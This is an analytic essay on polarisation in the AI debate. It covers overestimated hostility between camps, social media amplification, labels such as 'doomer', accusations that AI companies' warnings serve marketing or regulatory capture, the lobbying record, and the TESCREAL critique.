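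People can overestimate hostility even where there is plenty of it. In *Why partisans feel hated*, American Democrats and Republicans gave each other's party average ratings of only 18 to 22 on a feeling thermometer, and most still thought the other party rated theirs even lower. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes a similar finding about violence between Jews and Arabs. The vast majority of both groups opposed it, but each thought the other opposed it significantly less. So a safety researcher may well be right that many ethics researchers dislike the safety field, but could still overestimate how much they dislike it.

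### Which posts reach the other side

People form these beliefs partly from what they read, and a camp's opponents see an unusual selection of what it writes. Here is an illustrative calculation. Suppose 10% of a camp's posts are hostile to its opponents, and a hostile post is five times as likely as any other post to reach them. Out of every 100 posts, 10 are hostile and 90 are not. Counting each hostile post five times gives 50 against 90, so hostile posts make up 0.5/1.4, or about 36%, of what opponents see. In general,

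share seen = hk ÷ (hk + 1 − h),

where h is the true share of hostile posts and k is how many times as likely they are to get through. With k at 2 the share seen is 18%, and with k at 10 it is 53%.

The share of hostile people could be even smaller. Suppose the camp's hostile members post three times as often as everyone else, and post only hostile messages. Then fewer than 4% of members write the hostile 10% of posts. An opponent who complains that a third of the camp's posts are insults is accurately reporting what they have seen. They are wrong only if they treat those posts as typical of the camp's members.

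In US politics, posts about the other side are shared more. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.73 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of Congress. They counted each post's references to either political side, including politicians' names and terms like "far-right". Each word about the opposing side raised the odds of sharing by 67% on average. The increase was 35% to 57% for news outlets and 65% to 180% for members of Congress. The effect was, on average, almost five times as strong as that of negative emotional words.

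This analysis counted a polite sentence about an opponent the same as an insult, but readers' reactions suggest that many of the posts were unfriendly. On Facebook, each additional word about conservatives in a liberal outlet's post was associated with about 3.3 times as many "angry" reactions and 2.9 times as many "haha" reactions, which may often have meant mockery. These results are correlations, and Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) point out in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* that correlations leave it unclear why such language attracts attention.

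Rathje and colleagues did not measure how often posts crossed between sides, so the factor of five in the calculation remains a guess. They cite earlier research showing that people retweet their own side far more than the other, which suggests that much of the sharing took place within each camp. Sharing within a camp would still affect what members believe about their opponents, because the posts shared there are disproportionately about those opponents. Members can also see an insult from the other camp in a screenshot, with a scornful comment from an ally. Users call this "dunking", and Rathje and colleagues report that Jack Dorsey expressed concern about its popularity when he ran Twitter. Campaigns can also pay to show a post to more people.

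### Reading more anger than the writer felt

Readers can overestimate the outrage behind the posts that do reach them. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, used software to find tweets about heated topics in US politics. Within 15 minutes of each tweet being posted, they messaged its writer to ask how outraged and how happy the writer had felt while composing it. Other people, all Democrats or Republicans, then read the tweets without the writers' names and estimated those feelings. In three studies, readers rated the writers' outrage about 0.6 points higher on a 7-point scale than the writers had. They did not significantly overestimate happiness.

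The participants who used social media most to follow politics overestimated outrage the most, though the correlation was modest (about 0.2).

Authors might have understated how angry they had been, or exaggerated their anger in the tweets to impress their followers. If they exaggerated, readers would have understood the words correctly but misjudged the feelings. Brady and colleagues could not fully separate the readers' errors from the authors' exaggeration. Carriere (2026) found in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* that a processing error had duplicated some of the data in these three studies. The results held after Carriere corrected the error.

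Brady and colleagues then tested how individual tweets affect people's impression of a whole group. They built two mock Twitter feeds from tweets whose writers had reported equal outrage, but earlier readers had seen much more outrage in the tweets chosen for one feed than in those chosen for the other. Participants rated the collective outrage in the first feed at 5.82 out of 7, against 3.53 for the second. The choice of tweets made some difference almost inevitable. More surprisingly, 5.82 was also higher than the average rating the same tweets had received when people read them one at a time (5.30). Participants seem to have given the angriest tweets extra weight when they judged the group.

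In a further experiment with 1,200 people, those who saw the angrier-looking feed thought its members felt much colder towards the opposing party (15.6 on a feeling thermometer, against 48.2 for the other feed). They also considered outraged posts more appropriate for that network. This is probably an important step in turning private suspicion into a shared assumption. A newcomer who thinks everyone in a camp is furious with its opponents learns to see anger as the normal way for members to talk. Some will then express more anger than they feel, while doubters keep quiet because they believe they are outnumbered. Brady and colleagues measured what participants thought was appropriate, and these effects on behaviour are inferred from older research on conformity.

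### How much social media matters

Most social media platforms rank posts by the predicted chance that a user will like, share or reply to them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for users with the tweets they would have seen in chronological order. The ranked tweets were more emotional and more hostile to political opponents, and they left users feeling worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose.

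In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether exposure to hostile posts changes how people feel about political opponents. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down their feeds. The effect after ten days was small. Participants who had seen fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who had seen more felt about 2 points colder.

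Other findings suggest that platforms matter less than people often think. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant change in polarisation. This doesn't contradict Piccardi's result, because the switch changes much more than the number of hostile posts, but it suggests that turning off engagement ranking would not be enough to reduce polarisation. Rathje and colleagues also cite conflicting evidence. In one experiment, taking a break from Facebook reduced polarisation on policy issues, but polarisation has grown most among older Americans, who use social media least.

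The Stanford students were overestimating the gap between liberals and conservatives before social media existed, so ordinary conversation and news coverage can evidently produce false polarisation without a ranking algorithm. An AI camp that left X would probably keep most of its beliefs about its opponents.

### What labels do

"Doomer" is convenient in hostile posts because it is short and covers a lot of people. It can refer to someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain and wants an international ban on advanced AI, someone who puts the chance at 5% and works at an AI company, or a professor who signed the one-sentence extinction statement and has never said what governments should do. These people disagree about how likely disaster is and whether to build the technology at all. Opponents can similarly use "accelerationist" for an e/acc enthusiast, an investor who dislikes one bill,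 or an economist who thinks the risks are real but small.

A group label such as "doomers" makes an accusation hard to refute. If a critic says that a named researcher wants to shut down every AI company, people can check what that researcher has written. But when the accusation is about "doomers", one genuine example seems to prove it, and everyone else under the label shares the blame.

Many labels also imply a reason for the person's views. "Doomer" suggests a gloomy temperament, so the listener can explain the person's warning without considering evidence. "Shill" suggests payment, and "hype" suggests that someone has something to sell. Flattering names can also make a field's critics look bad. "AI safety" and "AI ethics" are ordinary names for fields of research, but a newcomer could take them to mean that critics of AI safety favour danger and that critics of AI ethics have no morals.

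The experimental evidence on labels is more limited than the examples suggest. Lees and Cikara cite research in which group labels made people's judgements of others less accurate, by prompting them to adjust sensible first guesses towards a stereotype. Robinson and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that everyone might have misjudged the conservatives so badly partly because the word "conservative" covers libertarians, traditionalists and authoritarians.

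Lees and Cikara's first experiment suggests that labels shouldn't get too much of the blame. They gave some participants a version in which "Party A" acted against "Party B", with no real names. These participants overestimated Party B's dislike about as much as others overestimated a real party's dislike. People seem to expect hostility as soon as they know that two groups are competing. If everyone stopped saying "doomer", people would probably still assume bad feeling, though they might more easily notice that those under the label disagree with one another.

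### How an accused group comes to look guilty

Suppose critics accuse a foundation that funds AI safety research of buying influence over government. Its staff stop giving interviews because they expect journalists to use their words against them. Its lawyers advise against answering questions in writing. A workshop that used to include critics becomes private, and the foundation's grant recipients move their discussions to a closed chat group. The critics then treat this secrecy as a sign that the foundation has something to hide. The same could happen to an AI company accused of concealing risks, or to ethics researchers who stop sharing drafts with AI companies that accuse them of being activists.

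There are signs of such caution in the AI debate, such as the references that Bristow and colleagues withheld. But the loop as a whole is a hypothesis assembled from separate findings, and its links have different kinds of support:

1. The accused group overestimates its accusers' hostility. Researchers have measured this error directly in many political conflicts.
2. It responds with hostility or withdrawal. Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, used a representative sample of 1,056 people and another of 2,707 whom they surveyed over time. They linked exaggerated beliefs about the other party's view to hostility. Lees and Cikara also cite research in which people who thought another group saw them as less than human came to see that group the same way. These findings support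 the hostile response better than the silent one.
3. With less contact, each side's picture of the other gets worse. Guvensoy (2025) studied Black and White people in Britain, Turks and Kurds in Turkey, and Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. People with more positive contact had more accurate beliefs about what the other group thought of them. That is a correlation, and people who already think well of the other group may simply seek more contact.
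4. The accusers treat the silence as a confession. This is an inference from naive realism and the bias-perception conflict spiral.

The last step depends on how people interpret silence. By Bayes' rule, silence is evidence of guilt only to the extent that guilty groups go quiet more often than innocent groups facing the same accusation. Suppose a critic initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the foundation is guilty. If 80% of guilty groups and 60% of innocent ones would stop talking, the critic should raise that estimate to 25% when the foundation goes silent. A critic who starts at the same 20% but underestimates how guarded innocent people become under attack, assuming that only 10% of innocent groups would stop talking, will arrive at 67%.

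If the foundation could settle the question by releasing one grant agreement, without much harm to anyone's privacy, an innocent foundation would have a strong reason to do so. Refusing would then be better evidence of guilt than a general retreat from public argument, such as staying away from a conference or being reluctant to answer insults online.

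## The claim that warnings about AI serve the companies that make them

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Many commentators looked for a business motive. Critics have attributed company leaders' warnings to commercial self-interest since 2023, though they disagree about how the companies benefit.

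### Three versions of the accusation

- The marketing claim is that talk of danger advertises the product, since an AI that could wipe out humanity could surely handle a customer's invoices. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, raised the possibility on a conservative website. AI Snake Oil had made a similar point about the pause letter in 2023.
- The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms the companies already cause. A writer for Flux asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and answered that it costs companies less to point to a hypothetical threat than to deal with immediate ones.
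- The capture claim is that companies use fear to get regulation that suits them, usually by shutting out competitors. The investor Roger McNamee, quoted by Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI want the government to ban cheaper open-source rivals "in the interest of safety".

People who say that AI companies benefit from their own warnings want very different policies. David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, wants fewer rules. *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) and *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argue that the government should regulate AI without leaving the details to the companies.

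### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known image for the capture claim comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. In a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle asked why some regulations win lasting support, and used the example of laws in the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Bootleggers wanted the laws kept because they profited while their legal competitors were closed.

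In Yandle's account, the Baptists are sincere, and they need not conspire with the bootleggers or even meet them. The theory also leaves open whether Sunday closing is a good idea.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the image to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software. He also wrote that people paid to worry about AI by universities, think tanks or activist groups are probably bootleggers too. This is a large change to the theory, because it treats a salary as a sign of insincerity. By the same reasoning, Andreessen would be a bootlegger, since his firm invests in AI start-ups and he argues against regulating them.

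In October 2023 two prominent researchers made the capture claim about particular companies. Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. He had alleged no motive when he disagreed with the extinction statement that spring. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and accused them of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post that Aussienomics reproduced. Meta released its own models for anyone to download, so restrictions on open models would have hurt it. LeCun therefore had an interest in the dispute too, though that doesn't make his accusation false.

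There are good reasons to worry about regulatory capture in the AI industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that encourage it: technology that changes quickly, companies that know far more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three. Legislators who know they don't understand the technology ask people who do, many of whom work for the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, adds that capture need not involve corruption. But it concedes that technology companies have in recent decades seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

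### Sacks against Anthropic

The most public exchange over capture began when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke about his fears at an AI safety conference in Berkeley. He later published the speech, in which he called AI a "real and mysterious creature". On 14 October 2025 Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

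Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes its central line, that AI should be "a matter of policy over politics". According to AllMind's summary, Amodei cited a $200 million agreement with the Department of Defense, growth in annualised revenue from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, and Anthropic's refusal to serve companies under Chinese control. He also defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on safety reporting, by noting that the law exempts start-ups.

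Only part of this reply answers Sacks. The defence contract and the revenue show that Anthropic is useful to the government and successful, but it could be both with or without a capture strategy. Turning away Chinese-owned customers cost it some revenue. The exemption for smaller developers matters most. SB 53's heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Anthropic but not its smaller rivals, so the law is unlikely to be a way to crush them.

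Sacks could answer that start-ups suffer indirectly, for instance if a large developer stops releasing models that they build on, or if 50 states each write their own rules. But even if the law had these effects, that would not show that Anthropic supported it in order to cause them.

Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) questioned whether Sacks was being hypocritical, given how many of the White House's AI advisers came from the technology business, and whether Anthropic was too, given the billions it was raising to build what it feared. Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, defended the company (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025). Sacks repeated his charge in August 2026, by then saying that Anthropic wanted rules that only it could easily follow (Fortune, 2026).

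### Do the warnings sell AI?

Testing the marketing claim requires a prediction that differs from what sincere concern would predict. A company that warns in order to sell should warn more when warnings help its business and stop when they hurt it, while a leader who believes the warnings will sometimes keep giving them even when they hurt the business.

By 2026 the warnings were causing some commercial trouble, which counts against the claim that they serve the companies that make them. Fortune reports that another of Amodei's critics blamed him for the public's poor opinion of AI, which had added to opposition to new data centres, and asked him to present the technology more positively. On 11 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that because of "everything happening with [AI] safety" the company would not sell shares to the public that year as planned.

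Altman may have had other reasons for the delay and given the most flattering one. McNamee thought cheaper Chinese models had put the American companies in "panic mode" before their share sales, and Legum notes that these models did many of the same things at a fraction of the cost. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that when Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion a year. The sales pitch and the warning can come from the same belief, because someone who thinks AI will soon outdo people at most work will expect both enormous profits and enormous danger.

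The claim that warnings are marketing is plausible for some vague boasts about dangerous power, but it explains specific predictions of disaster poorly. Saying "This model is too powerful to release" flatters the product, so companies have reason to say it whether or not it's true. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. It is harder to see how that estimate would appeal to customers.

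Even some of the industry's sharpest critics reject this claim. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, wrote that the warnings were not just hype, because the people giving them believed them. He added that their belief gave no one else a reason to believe the warnings.

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Experiments can test the distraction claim. If people have only so much concern to give, those who hear about extinction should care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits. All then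 said how worried they were about various risks.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms whatever they had read. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about discrimination. But they measured what people said soon after reading some headlines, and years of coverage could have a different effect. Newspapers, legislatures and research funders also have limited space, time and money, even if readers' concern is not limited. A parliamentary committee that holds six hearings on runaway AI has fewer dates left for hearings on surveillance. *Brainrot* (2026) makes this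 institutional version of the argument, claiming that companies and technical researchers largely decide which AI risks are recognised, so problems such as addiction and the loss of human skills get less attention than they deserve.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the warnings distract the public, but the accusation is about what companies intend, and a company could try to distract people and fail. Extinction would be a poor choice of subject for that purpose, though. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about existential risk have not mobilised people for long, whereas concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

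Company lobbying offers another test. If Flux's writer is right that immediate harms are the expensive ones for companies, a company free to choose should try to remove the laws that address those harms. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. The laws it would have overridden were therefore mostly about catastrophic risk, the supposed distraction. Politics could also explain this, since few members of Congress would vote to repeal child-safety laws.

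### What the companies lobbied for

Lobbying is the best evidence on the capture claim, but critics can easily make any position fit. They can say a company supports a rule to burden its rivals or opposes it to avoid the cost. An accusation that fits both cases can't predict what the company will do unless critics specify what kind of rule they think it wants.

Sacks, Ng and LeCun accuse companies of wanting strict rules that would hurt competitors more than themselves. If they are right, we would expect the largest companies to lobby for licences, limits on open models and duties that small firms can't afford. Altman came close to this in May 2023, when he suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable systems, though he also said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Since then, the large companies have mostly lobbied against strict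 rules or asked for weaker ones.

| Proposal | Companies or leaders in favour | Companies opposing it or seeking to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sought lighter duties for makers of general-purpose AI |
| California's SB 1047, 2024: safety plans and legal liability for developers of very expensive models | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after changes it had asked for | OpenAI, Google and Meta |
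| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Anthropic |
| California's SB 53, 2025: published safety plans and incident reports | Anthropic | OpenAI asked that following certain federal or European arrangements count as compliance; industry trade groups opposed the bill |

Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. Belshaw's *AIs and alignment with human values* quotes a passage criticizing OpenAI for lobbying for lighter regulation while publicly calling for more government involvement. This is evidence of a gap between public statements and private lobbying, but it is the reverse of the plot Ng described, in which companies spread fear to get stricter laws.

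California's SB 1047 was a clearer test of the claim. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which almost no start-up could afford. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, although a company that wanted safety rules for its own benefit might have supported it. Anthropic at first asked the state to remove a planned new regulator and to punish developers mainly after harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

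Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits the sincere explanation better. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* describes the company as the only major AI lab to endorse the bill, and remarks that a sophisticated strategist would probably not have picked a fight with the federal government. But Anthropic said the bill would write into law practices that it and other leading developers already followed, so the endorsement is weak evidence that the company would make sacrifices. Supporting a mild law can also serve a company's interests by heading off a harsher one.

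In a second kind of capture, companies weaken regulation until it hardly restrains them. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and the experts were mainly worried about this kind. They feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider) in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in ten. These are expert opinions, and the study did not measure how much industry influence changed any law. The interviews do show that "capture" can refer to opposite outcomes, and the table contains much more evidence for weak rules than for strict ones.

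*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the company's leaked draft bill is weak. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in June the company had asked Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one. Under the October draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department's judgement and would have to consider the harm to the developer. Outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves.

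Safety advocates considered the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July that would also override many state laws. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim wrote that it read like business interests winning out over safety concerns, though he thought its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

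The draft is bad evidence for Sacks's claim, because self-certified evaluators would be cheap for a start-up to hire and Anthropic's rivals would get the same protection from a government block. It is better evidence that Anthropic was protecting itself. Hashim and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggest a more specific motive than profit: Anthropic feared how officials might use new powers against it after the Trump administration had targeted the company.

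Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to change it. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amodei said in December that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone further than they were supposed to. If so, the draft is weaker evidence of Amodei's own motives than of the motives of the people who wrote it, since a company's lobbyists and its founder may want different things. That month he also pressed Congress again to adopt his proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes their reception outside Anthropic as chilly, which suggests that if the aim was to capture the government, it had made little progress.

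### Scott Alexander's rebuttal

The most detailed defence of the warnings came from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and is himself worried about AI. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he calls the marketing, distraction and capture stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

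To show what outside experts think, Alexander cites a large survey in which over half of AI researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. He also names people who gave something up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Someone who risks that much money to give a warning very probably believes it.

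This refutes the idea that companies invented the danger to sell software. It is much weaker evidence against the capture claim, because Yandle's theory assumes that the Baptists are sincere. Even if Kokotajlo is a Baptist, we can't infer from that whether Altman is a bootlegger. Alexander also asserts that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders or former employees. To establish that, he would need to know what share of each group does so, which a list of famous examples can't show.

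The argument from early statements is stronger because it concerns the people accused. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not work in technology at the time, took part in a strategy discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. The record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he worked mainly on safety and hoped rival organisations could be brought to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to prevent an arms race. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

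A simple calculation shows how much such a record should count. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a company leader's warnings are sincere or invented for profit, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that 60% of sincere leaders would have voiced the same fear years before they had a company, against 10% of insincere ones. (These numbers are made up for illustration.) The record is then six times likelier if the leader is sincere:

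1 × (0.60 ÷ 0.10) = 6.

The odds become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. A more suspicious listener who started at 10% would end at 40%. The 2017 interview should not multiply the odds by six again, because someone who had discussed the danger at such length in 2013 was likely to mention it four years later whatever happened in between.

Not every leader's record is as good as Amodei's. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He helped found OpenAI only ten months later, that December, so he could already have been thinking about a company when he gave the warning.

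Early statements also can't establish what motivates someone now. Amodei could have been sincere in 2013 and have since learned to emphasise the dangers that suit Anthropic, such as those of Chinese or openly released models, and to say less about others. He could also believe everything he publishes but time it for commercial reasons. And a sincere belief that AI is dangerous does not show that a proposed law is the best remedy. A transcript from 2013 therefore has no bearing on the leaked draft, which concerned a dispute about remedies.

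Alexander's remaining argument, that the plots would be stupid, has some support. The warnings have made the White House hostile to Anthropic and given opponents of data centres another reason to protest. But companies do try bad strategies, and this one does not look obviously bad from the outside. Karpf reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was beating OpenAI and had been profitable for two quarters in a row. Anthropic's products may explain that success better than its warnings do, but the warnings evidently did not prevent it.

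### When belief and advantage coincide

A company leader can easily be sincere and pursuing an advantage at the same time, though both the accusers and Alexander tend to assume it must be one or the other. People who think AI will transform the world have unusually strong reasons both to fear it and to start a company that builds it, so it is unsurprising that some founders worry. Once they have the company, they will find it easy to believe the world is safer with that company in the lead, and research on the bias blind spot suggests they won't notice if self-interest has helped to persuade them.

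Reason's article makes an accusation of this kind, describing the industry's leaders as true believers whose almost religious fear of superintelligence leads them to push for an unaccountable monopoly. Noah's and Stoller's objections to letting companies write the rules would hold even if every executive were sincere.

Some AI safety plans call for safety-minded companies to get ahead. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause on AI development. As a fallback, he wants companies that take the danger seriously to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can stop near the end and use their lead to make the technology safe. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, compared this with a tech entrepreneur's openly domineering case for winning the race. He found the tone completely different but the plans "basically the exact same thing", since in both the good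 side builds powerful AI as fast as it can. Buterin's own summary shows that the plans differ near the end, when Alexander's companies are supposed to work on safety before they release anything, but until then an observer would see both kinds of company racing.

Adding this possibility changes the calculation. Divide the sincere half of the listener's starting estimate equally, giving 25% to leaders whose interests play no part in their warnings and 25% to leaders who are sincere but whose interests also shape what they say. The other 50% stays with insincerity. Both kinds of sincere leader would have spoken up early, so each keeps the 60% figure:

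| Explanation | Before | Chance of early warnings | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, interests play no part | 25% | 60% | 43% |
| Sincere, interests also shape the warnings | 25% | 60% | 43% |
| Insincere | 50% | 10% | 14% |

The leader is still 86% likely to be sincere. But the listener has learned nothing about whether a sincere leader is also acting out of self-interest, and the chance of that is still 50%. Most of the evidence in this dispute has the same limitation. Sincere leaders would sign the extinction statement, speak at safety conferences, support a law that burdens them little and keep building, whether or not they were also acting out of self-interest.

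Telling sincere warnings from self-serving ones requires cases in which safety and advantage conflict. Employees face this conflict when they must give up shares to speak freely. Companies face it when a rule would slow them more than their competitors, or when they can adopt a burdensome safeguard before anyone requires it. In his September essay, Amodei called on the leading companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to their models and training. Anthropic could grant that access on its own, at some risk to its secrets and schedule. Legum, writing within a week of the essay, saw no substantive sign that the company was holding back its own development.

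## The claim that an ideology or a funded network is behind the warnings

Commercial gain can't explain why academics and non-profit researchers with no stake in an AI company warn about extinction. Critics say instead that these people share a suspect ideology, or that a few rich donors have manufactured their concern. Both explanations have supporters on the political left and right.

### The TESCREAL argument

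In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, one of the critics of the pause letter, coined the acronym TESCREAL. They set out the argument behind it in a paper that the journal First Monday published in 2024. The letters stand for seven movements:

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, prominent in the early 1990s.
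- Singularitarianism expects AI to improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to settling space and re-engineering the universe.
- Rationalism is the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism and longtermism supply the last three letters.

The acronym began as shorthand. Torres explains in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that whenever the draft mentioned someone like Nick Bostrom, it had to list all the movements he was connected with.

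*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the argument. Early eugenicists tried to change the human population over generations by encouraging people with traits they valued to have children and preventing others from doing so. Some also imagined creating a species superior to ours, and Torres traces transhumanism to that idea. Genetic engineering later made it conceivable to alter people within one generation, and a second wave of eugenics emerged in the 1990s. Its supporters say they have nothing to do with the old movement's discrimination.

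Gebru and Torres doubt that. They argue that all seven movements share transhumanism's ancestry because they are closely connected to it, and that many people belong to several of the movements. They also argue that the old prejudices remain pervasive. Their evidence includes offensive statements by leading figures, a general preoccupation with intelligence, and support for Charles Murray, who is known for his writing on race and IQ.

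They say the bundle now drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any mental work a person can. They see the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction as "two sides of the same coin". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the summary by Gebru's institute, DAIR, adds that the movement uses the language of safety "to evade accountability".

One of their arguments is about engineering and doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced, engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific job, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety.

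### How much of the argument is history

Transhumanism did have early links to eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the term in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later.

Some living people also fit most of the labels in the acronym TESCREAL. By Torres's account, Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, helped found longtermism, and defined existential risk in transhumanist terms in his first paper on it. His institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and his book *Superintelligence* discusses raising human intelligence through genetic selection. Marc Andreessen has embraced the word "TESCREAList", according to Prospect. Torres knows these circles firsthand, having been a longtermist for many years.

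However, the ideologies in the bundle are less closely linked than the acronym suggests. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that she did not know what Cosmism was until she and Torres were reading a 2007 book on AGI for their paper. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked on a podcast that he was apparently great friends with cosmists but had never met one.

Gebru and Torres also had trouble naming a belief that everyone in the bundle holds. Gebru said the movements in the second half of the acronym don't have to be transhumanist, and suggested that they all share a utilitarian urge to maximise something. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but said transhumanists, effective altruists and longtermists don't have to be utilitarians.

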